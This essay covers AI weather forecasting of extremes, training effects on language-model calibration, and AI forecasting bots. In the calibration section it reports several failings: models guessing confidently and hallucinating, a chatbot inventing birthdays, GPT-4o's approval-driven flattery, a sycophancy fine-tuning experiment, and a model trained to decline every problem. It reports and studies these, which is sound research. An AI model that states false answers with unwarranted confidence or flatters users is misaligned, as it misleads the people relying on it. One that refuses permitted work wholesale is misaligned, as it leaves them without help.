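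Forecasters must still decide how far to trust such a model while a storm is approaching. On 7 October, the Hurricane Center moved its forecast track for Isaias east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's (EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). Moving only part of the way is reasonable when models disagree, because people struggle to plan around a forecast that swings back and forth.

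### Why the best average can be a bad warning

Many early AI weather models produced a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error. This can blur extreme weather. Suppose 100 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely, and none on the other. If a model forecasts f mm for a town, its expected squared error there is

0.5 × (100 − f)² + 0.5 × f²

Suppose 100 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely, and a model is trained to minimise expected squared error. The error for each town is smallest, at 2,500, when the model forecasts 50 mm for both. A model that picks one town for all the rain has an expected squared error of 5,000, because it is right half the time and 100 mm out in both towns the other half. Training therefore favours a forecast of 50 mm for both towns, an outcome that can't happen. If each town's drains can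 cope with 60 mm, the forecast implies that neither will flood, though one certainly will.

An ensemble solves this by keeping the possibilities separate. If half its forecasts put the rain on one town and half on the other, the forecast for each town is a 50% chance of 100 mm. Centres that use physics-based models produce ensembles by running the models from slightly different starting conditions.

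Developers of learned models need a training method that rewards the right amount of spread. For WeatherNext 2, Google used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − half the average distance between forecasts

If half of a large ensemble forecasts 0 mm for a town and half forecasts 100 mm, its score is 50 − 25 = 25 whether the town gets 0 mm or 100 mm. If every forecast is 50 mm, the score is 50 − 0 = 50. The blurred forecast, which did better on squared error, scores twice as badly as the ensemble that includes both outcomes. GenCast, another Google model, instead uses diffusion, which turns random noise into a plausible forecast and produces a different one each time.

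### Can AI forecast a record?

Even an ensemble might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading single-forecast AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They used ERA5 to find the hottest, coldest and windiest conditions from 1979 to 2017 for each place and calendar month. Then they looked for later weather that broke these records and found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020 alone.

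The AI models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, in ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew the further the weather exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have trouble extrapolating and that agencies should not yet rely on them alone for early warnings.

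Two studies from October 2026 dispute that explanation. Both point out that a model trained on squared error predicts an average, while HRES is a single simulation and can reach an extreme. Choosing cases after the event makes the averaged forecast look even worse. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 37 °C or 41 °C. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 39 °C. This forecast has no bias over all days, but a researcher who looks only at days when the record fell will find it 2 °C too low every time.

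Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also examining cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the two-day forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking for record heat and cold depended on which data were treated as the truth. The AI models had smaller errors when judged against ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when judged against ECMWF's own starting conditions. For the strength of record winds, HRES did better against both.

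Wessel and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing AI ensembles against a physics-based ensemble. They evaluated forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from WeatherNext 2, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely publish raw output.

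| | ECMWF | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles were also well calibrated. At a lead time of three days, record heat occurred about 1.5 times as often as ECMWF's raw ensemble predicted, but almost exactly as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, so much of ECMWF's disadvantage in missed records came from errors that a simple correction could fix. But the corrected ensemble also predicted records too often, so its Brier score improved less.

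The forecasts did worse when checked against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles still beat ECMWF, but 50–52% of records were hotter than every one of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF. Part of the reason may be that a forecast for a whole grid square smooths out local peaks, but a hospital preparing for a heatwave has to deal with the temperature where its patients are.

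### Fewer false alarms or better warnings?

Van Velthoven and colleagues also studied 2022 but tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, up to ten days ahead. They examined how the forecasts performed as the weather went further beyond the old record, measuring that distance in units of normal local variation. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' errors were 18–34% smaller than ECMWF's on a version of CRPS that counts only the record-breaking range. At two units beyond the record, they were 55–62% smaller.

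Most of that larger advantage came from WeatherNext 2 predicting fewer records that never happened. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. It occurred in only 28 cases (counting each place and time separately), and in those WeatherNext 2's errors were 18% larger than ECMWF's. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since people may stop responding to warnings that keep proving wrong. But they don't help when the heat does arrive, and 28 cases, some probably from the same heatwave, are too few to show which system would help more.

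The results for extreme cold were more encouraging. In the 203 deepest cases, WeatherNext 2's average error two days ahead was about half ECMWF's. Wind was harder to forecast. WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, lost their advantage on the deepest records at long range, and a small version of GenCast did worse than ECMWF throughout. Of the four models, only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead at every range and depth.

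Newer models have closed the gap for record heat on most measures, but nobody has shown that they have closed it for every kind of extreme weather. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable, and neither October study tested rainfall forecasts. Tropical cyclones and extreme rain are the events for which many communities most need a warning, but Wessel and colleagues say it remains open whether AI models can forecast either beyond the historical record.

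Zhang's university proposes remedies that include adding simulated disasters to the training data and combining learned models with physics-based ones (KIT, 2026). Outsiders can't always check whether such remedies work. Zhang told Physics World that technology companies have not made some of the newest models public.

### What private models need from public agencies

Even company-owned AI models depend on public weather services. Developers train them on ERA5, and in the tests by Wessel and colleagues, Google's operational models began each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions. Researchers have started to build models that forecast directly from observations. These models would not need a physics-based estimate of current conditions, but they would still need data from satellites, stations and balloons.

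Cuts to public observation are a concern for everyone who uses a forecast. More than 1,000 staff at NOAA lost their jobs or accepted buyouts in 2025 under the Trump administration's cuts. Dineen reports that the US weather service has since filled 280 positions but still has hundreds fewer staff than before. There is no evidence that AI caused these cuts.

In April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after the local weather office had forecast no chance of tornadoes. The National Weather Service had missed or delayed several balloon launches in the region that morning. Staff shortages may have caused those problems, and the problems may have contributed to the forecast error, but nobody has established either link. A spokesperson said NOAA's models showed "no evidence of degradation". Brian Tang, a meteorologist at the University at Albany, expects forecasts to stay about as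 accurate as they are now and thinks the cuts are more likely to slow future improvement.

A missed balloon launch can create an externality, because the agency saves the cost of the launch while any loss of accuracy affects every forecast that would have used the data, including Google's. Accurate AI forecasts could make the problem worse if politicians took them as proof that public weather services are no longer needed and cut those services. The cuts would then make the AI forecasts less accurate.

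### What public agencies need from private models

Agencies are also coming to depend on companies. For three-day forecasts in 2025, the Hurricane Center's best alternative to DeepMind's model was HCCA, whose average error was 21 nautical miles (39 km) larger. If Google stopped supplying its forecasts mid-season, the centre could lose some of that accuracy and would not be able to train a replacement within a week.

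An agency's exposure depends on what the company shares with it. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran three of their four AI models themselves, using open code, but had to take WeatherNext 2's forecasts from an archive. An agency that has only archived forecasts can check their accuracy, but it can't test the model on an imagined storm or keep it running if the company withdraws. Even a copy of the model would need upkeep because, as Zhang and colleagues note, AI models tend to do worse the further they get from the years they trained on, a form of distribution shift.

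Free access to a company's forecasts doesn't guarantee that they will continue. An agency that builds them into its warnings needs a licence that covers emergency use, advance notice of changes to the model and, ideally, the right to run a copy if the service ends. Google has an incentive to keep a successful and widely praised service running but no obligation to do so, and it had none when it discontinued Flu Trends.

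An agency that depends on a commercial supplier is best protected by having a good public alternative. It loses less if the supplier withdraws, and it can bargain for better terms. Technology companies had a head start, but ECMWF and NOAA now have AI ensembles that forecast Isaias well. These public models don't have to match Google's to serve this purpose, though they do need staff to maintain them.

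### Wider risks for climate services

*Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* by Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026) considers the same dependence in Europe. Climate services turn climate data into advice, such as where a city should expect floods or which crops a farmer should plant. Larosa and colleagues divide these services into an upstream part, where mostly public bodies collect data and run the main models, and a downstream part, where mostly private firms adapt the results for customers.

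The four researchers scored 72 risks and opportunities from 1 to 4. They rated the opportunities slightly higher on average (2.56, against 2.25 for the risks). Political opportunities, such as European AI models under democratic control, scored highest among the opportunities (3.13), and political risks, such as private ownership of critical infrastructure, scored highest among the risks (3.00). Dependence on proprietary models (3.25) and uncertainty about who is liable when AI makes an error (3.00) were among the most serious downstream economic risks. Suppliers can also change their terms of service without asking. Commercial incentives may favour tools for banks and insurers over tools for poor communities that face the same floods but can't pay as much.

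The scores are weak evidence because they record the opinions of the paper's own authors, who often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, well below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. The paper is more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as a ranking.

Larosa and colleagues mainly propose keeping essential data, models and early warnings under public control and letting companies compete to build products on top of them. They think dependence on companies arises chiefly downstream, because bodies such as ECMWF still control their own computers and models. The Hurricane Center's experience suggests that it can also arise upstream, since the agency now consults a private model when forecasting a hurricane's path.

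### Is there a trade-off?

In a sense, early AI weather models traded accuracy on extremes for lower average error. Developers trained and compared them on average error, which favored blurred forecasts and hid the harm to forecasts of extremes, because record-breaking weather is too rare to affect an average much. An agency that chose a model by that score could have ended up with worse warnings of the most dangerous weather.

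That trade-off came from the choice of score and was not permanent. In forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's raw ensemble by 25% for temperatures in general and by 24% for record heat, so Google didn't have to give up ordinary accuracy to forecast extremes better. Performance and public benefit have so far risen together for heat and hurricane tracks, but the evidence on wind is mixed and there is none on extreme rain.

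Competition doesn't appear to have reduced safety in AI weather forecasting, and it may have improved it. No published evidence shows a developer cutting tests short to beat a rival. The Hurricane Center publishes the errors of each model side by side, including its own, so a company gains more from accurate forecasts than from marketing. Hospitals had no comparable record of errors when they adopted the first Epic sepsis model.

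Public verification works less well for rare events, because an agency may wait decades for enough of them to compare two models. Until then, running a physics-based model alongside the learned ones is a safeguard in case they forecast a rare event badly. The physics-based model also supplies the starting conditions that most learned models still need, so it is useful even in a season when their forecasts are better, as they were for Isaias.

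## How training for correct answers distorts stated probabilities

Training on squared error led early AI weather models to blur extremes. Developers of language models mostly mark answers right or wrong, which encourages the opposite fault, overconfidence. A model trained this way can answer more questions correctly and still be badly calibrated, because it states wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A person who asks a chatbot how likely something is may have only the chatbot's stated confidence to judge whether the answer is doubtful.

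### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a language model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If the test also deducts 3 points for each error, the same guess scores

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and "I don't know" becomes the better answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep producing hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, because under right-or-wrong marking a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

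Scoring wrong answers the same as declined ones can have a large effect on a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a 30% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. One guesses at all 40, gets 12 right, and scores 72. The other declines to answer them and scores 60. The first model ranks higher, although it gave 28 wrong answers and the second gave none. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the first would score −12 and the second would still score 60.

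Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. The researchers therefore doubt that adding special tests for hallucination will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

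They would change the main benchmarks instead. Each question would tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and the deduction for an error would match. For a threshold t, the deduction is t / (1 − t):

| Answer only if more than this confident | Points deducted for an error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

A guess then gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for errors. Stating the threshold in the question lets one model adjust to it and do best on both lenient and strict tests. Otherwise, a model that guesses more often would do best on lenient tests, and one that guesses less often would do best on strict tests.

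This argument is about incentives, and Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in Nature, also concludes that judging models by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. The survey of benchmarks is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it can't show how much of the guessing the incentive causes. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that blames the whole field's benchmarks is convenient for a developer.

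### How training changes a model's confidence

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The model scores worse when it assigns the wrong probability to what comes next. If raising or lowering all its high probabilities would improve the score, training tends to make that change, so models usually finish this stage fairly well calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

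Reinforcement learning that scores answers only as correct or incorrect can make a model overconfident even while it makes the model more accurate. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has a 40% chance. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always picks A is right in 60%. Training therefore pushes the probability of choosing A towards 100%. Anyone who reads that probability as the model's confidence will see near-certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

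The same reward does not depend on how confident the model says it is. A correct answer earns 1 point whether the model adds "I am 60% sure" or "I am certain", and a wrong answer earns nothing either way. The reward therefore neither encourages nor corrects overstated confidence.

Training on human approval can encourage overconfidence. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers, then train a reward model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models pick up this preference. The paper cites earlier work for this and doesn't measure how strong the preference is. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update similarly came partly from training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

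Approval training can cause overconfidence even if people don't prefer confident wording. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute this overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a model trained on their choices may give that answer almost all the probability instead of 60%. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency leads the model to put most of its probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that option is right.

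Xiao and colleagues found that, after training on preferences, the models they tested had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 14 to 20 percentage points. Further training on questions and answers from particular subjects reduced the gap to between 2.4 and 6.5 points without making the models less capable, so the original models had not reached the point where better calibration requires giving up accuracy. The researchers found that trade-off only when they pushed accuracy higher still.

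### What ordinary training did to stated confidence

The GPT-4 and Xiao results concern the probabilities a model gives to options A to D, which most users never see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these probabilities can be well calibrated when the confidence the model states in words is not, and vice versa.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured a model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. After training, they asked the model to give a numerical confidence with each answer.

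The researchers measure calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. A score of zero is perfect. The table compares the original model with one given ordinary right-or-wrong training and one trained with the researchers' remedy, a calibration reward.

| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
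|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made the model better calibrated and much more accurate on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

Both results make sense if the trained model stated nearly 100% confidence on every question. Its calibration error would then equal its share of wrong answers, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other set, and these figures match the table almost exactly. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high, not because the model got better at recognising doubtful answers. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50 on both sets, so it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong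 ones.

The model was already badly overconfident before ordinary training, so the training didn't create the problem, but it made the large error on unfamiliar questions somewhat larger. A second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, gave a similar result. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 56% to 73% and calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but on other subjects calibration error rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

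### Training a model to flatter

If rewarding approval damages calibration, deliberately training a model to flatter should damage it more. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 point for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words expressing certainty could add up to 0.5.

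Sahoo compared the flattery model with an untrained copy and a copy trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, to separate the effect of flattery from that of training in general. All three answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. The calibration error was 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 for the trivia model and 0.103 for the flattery model.

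The difference of 0.006 between the first and the last is tiny and not statistically significant. If flattery training had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time (p = 0.38). "Collapse" is therefore much too strong a word for what Sahoo found. The result doesn't prove that flattery training is harmless either, because the flattery model's margin of error, from 0.082 to 0.135, leaves room for a larger effect.

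Sahoo also applied a statistical correction to each model's probabilities, using 200 of the questions to fit it and the other 800 to test it. The calibration error fell to 0.042 for the flattery model, 0.037 for the trivia model and 0.060 for the untrained one. Sahoo interprets the gap between the first two as damage that the correction couldn't remove. But after the correction, the flattery model was better calibrated than the untrained one, which is hard to reconcile with lasting damage.

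The training may have been too weak to show an effect. It lasted only 750 steps, and Qwen3-8B tended to correct the planted error even before training, as it did in two of three sample prompts. The measurement may also have missed the effect. Sahoo rewarded confident wording but measured the probabilities of options A to D, so the model could have begun to sound more certain to users without any change in the results. Repeating the study and asking the model for its confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, would be a better test.

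### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model give a confidence with each answer and to include that confidence in the reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term after the minus sign is the answer's Brier score, so the model loses points when it is confident in a wrong answer or doubtful about a right one.

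Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of

0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36

If the model states 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.20. Understating its confidence doesn't help either, since stating 30% scores an average of 0.27.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model always maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence accurately. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0%, is perfectly calibrated but earns nothing.

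The proof depends on the Brier score having a maximum penalty. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade probabilities, has no maximum penalty. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average even if the model stated its confidence accurately, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

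The Brier version worked well on the kind of question the model had trained on. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.03, while accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of ordinary training. In mathematics, the error was 0.10 and accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary training. Calibration on unfamiliar subjects was better than with ordinary training but still poor, with errors of 0.21 for the HotpotQA model and 0.25 for the mathematics model. If the researchers asked for several answers to one unfamiliar question, the model's stated confidence in them could still add up to more than 100%, even when only one could be right.

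Part of the improvement came from having the model write about possible flaws in its answer before giving a confidence, which lengthened its average response from 92 tokens (pieces of text) to 249. The new reward mattered more. The model trained on it had a calibration error of 0.09 even without the written analysis. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

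One variant did involve a clear trade-off. Before training the model on mathematics, the researchers showed it 500 worked examples of how to discuss its own doubts. This gave the best calibration of any method in that experiment, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 47.8% before any training to 43.8%.

### When the calibration reward loses accuracy

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) reported a problem with Damani and colleagues' reward. They used it to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics for 1,000 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME, the competition mathematics test, peaked at around step 400 and then declined, while its Brier score generally kept improving. A smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up using only three levels of confidence: 0%, 10% and 20%.

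This is consistent with the proof, which identifies the best response but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Arora and colleagues point out that the reward combines two quantities, so it doesn't necessarily rise and fall with accuracy.

The formula suggests a more specific explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it. If the model's confidence is q, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. That difference is 2 points at 100% confidence, 0.2 at 10%, and zero at 0%. Ordinary training gives 1 point more for a right answer, whatever the model's confidence. A model that has learned to give low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little by getting better at them, and AIME problems are hard for a model this small.

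Arora and colleagues prefer to train models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. They tried giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and something in between, such as 0.4, for "I don't know". With a standard training method, the smaller model learned to decline every training problem. If declining scores 0.4, a model that solves fewer than 40% of problems scores higher by declining, and once it always declines, it produces no correct answers to learn from.

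To avoid this, they maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

Here, c runs from 0 for a bold model towards 1 for a cautious one. As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a model that always declines still has a strong incentive to start solving problems.

With this method, the larger model's errors on AIME fell from 79.1% of problems at the boldest setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At the most cautious setting, the model declined to answer at least 73% of the problems. A benchmark that reports only accuracy treats errors and refusals alike, so it would show the small loss in correct answers and give the developer no credit for the drop in errors.

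Caution sometimes improved performance as well. Arora and colleagues trained another model to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. Rewarding it for avoiding mines, even when it didn't finish the puzzle, increased its success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced the share of games it lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to win.

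Declining to answer is less useful in forecasting. A city deciding whether to evacuate, for example, needs a probability even when nobody can be sure of the outcome. Rewarding accurate probabilities therefore remains the more relevant remedy for forecasting tools, despite its problems.

### Does competition keep models overconfident?

The experiments measured what training does to small open models. They don't show how well calibrated the leading commercial models are, or why a company would keep using methods that harm calibration.

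Competition is a plausible reason. A company whose model declined doubtful questions would fall behind rivals whose models guess on leaderboards, the public rankings of models by benchmark score. It might also lose users who like confident answers. Even a company that adopted a calibration reward could undo its effect by also rewarding user approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score designed to reward accurate probabilities stops doing so once high confidence also earns a separate reward. If approval added 0.002 points to Damani and colleagues' reward for each percentage point of stated confidence, a model would maximize its expected reward by stating 70% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

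Companies seem to say little publicly about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results for dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI had done so for GPT-4. The researchers offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Companies could also be measuring calibration privately.

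However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame convention rather than commercial pressure for leaving out calibration. They find that academic papers on new models and benchmarks regularly omit it too, and one of the nine reports was on OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Noncommercial researchers also want their models to rank highly, so leaderboards could encourage guessing even without commercial competition.

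Competition also hasn't stopped companies from reducing hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less than earlier models. Customers who can check a chatbot's answers have a reason to switch to a more reliable one when they catch it inventing facts.

The idea that competition sustains overconfidence is therefore a hypothesis, but researchers could test it. If a major leaderboard began deducting points for errors, they could check whether the next models from companies competing for its top places guessed less often, and whether models from other developers changed less. A company could test the influence of users by randomly giving them the same answers with either accurate or inflated confidence, then recording which version they preferred and whether they were still using it months later. If users liked the inflated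 version at first but left after it misled them, their preference for confidence would be a weaker explanation for why companies keep training models this way.

Outsiders could also compare commercial and nonprofit models of similar ability on the same questions. If both were equally overconfident, commercial competition would probably not be the main cause. This comparison would take relatively little work, because most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, and researchers would only need to add a question about the model's confidence.

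## Language models as forecasters of public events

In the main public contests, AI systems built on language models now forecast elections, business results and world affairs about as accurately as professional human forecasters. A city or health ministry could buy such forecasts for a few dollars each. The contests are good evidence of average accuracy on questions that are settled within months. They provide much less evidence about rare disasters, events far in the future, or what happens when many public bodies rely on models that make the same mistakes.

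### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster, or forecasting bot, is usually a program that calls a language model several times. Metaculus, an online platform where people and bots forecast public events, runs simple bots of its own to compare models. One question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A typical bot handles a question like this as follows:

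1. The program collects the question, some background and the exact rules for deciding the answer.
2. It searches for recent news and summarises what it finds.
3. A language model notes how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. It then gives a probability.
4. The program collects several such drafts and combines them, often by taking the median.
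5. Once the answer is known, Metaculus scores the forecast.

If five draft forecasts give 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 70%, the median is 20% and the average is 28%. Using the median limits the effect of one wild draft, but this is a drawback if that draft came from the only search that found an important news story.

For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. The builder of one of the best bots thought good research was what distinguished a bot from the others. That bot once had to predict how many cities a web page would list. It counted 29 dots on the page's map, found that the page dated from 2022, and learned from LinkedIn that the page's author had since changed jobs. It gave a 90% chance that the number would still be 29, and the builder said the bot did very well on the question.

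Elaborate methods often did not improve results. One bot combined 54 predictions for each question and was still among the less competitive in the group. Simple errors could badly hurt a bot's performance. One bot misread a foreign-language website, and another treated a date in the coming May as already past.

### How close the contests are

A forecaster's record means little without a comparison. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. Metaculus therefore compares forecasters on the same questions, using the probability that each gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against people is

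100 × ln(bots' probability / people's probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and people gave it 70%, the bots score about −15. A score of zero means the two did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of leading bots scored against a team of professional forecasters in six contests.

| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals |
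|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

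The contests are too small to prove that the professionals and the bots are equally good. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the early 2026 comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error from −4.9 to 2.4. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The design was otherwise fair to both sides, since Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and picked the bot team by its results on other questions.

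The best human forecasters still have an edge over the best single bot. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in early 2026, and four did in the summer.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes results like these as closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests, although he works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. With so many entrants, one who isn't the best forecaster can also win by luck.

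An ordinary chatbot does not forecast as well as the winning bots. Metaculus entered a simple bot in the spring 2026 Cup, and it came 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters (*AI Forecasting in 2026*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute announced its finding in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because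 people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are harder to beat. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which serves as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, that 442 of them scored worse than the price they had received, and that none beat it by more than luck could explain. A public body should therefore expect little benefit from buying an AI forecast where a busy market already exists. The case for buying one is stronger for questions nobody bets on.

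### Questions the contests leave out

Forecasting contests include too few disasters to test how well bots predict them. Suppose a bot gives each of 99 independent possible disasters a 1% chance, but the true chance of each is 2%. There is still a 41% chance that at most one happens, which would be consistent with the bot's forecasts.

One surprising outcome can also decide a contest. If the professionals give a disaster a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points on that question. In a contest of 99 questions, this lowers their average by 2.3 points, more than the gap in either 2026 contest. The narrow gap may therefore partly reflect which surprises occurred that season.

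Another reason forecasts of distant events are difficult to test is that nobody can wait 20 years to score them. Builders sometimes test their bots on old questions instead, but the bot may find the answer in its search results. One builder told Dhawka and colleagues that someone had edited an article after the event, and the supposedly archived copy gave away part of the answer.

Forecasts about AI have been poor even over short periods. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander presents this as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress. Understanding AI reported that in November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. One miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting,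 since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence.

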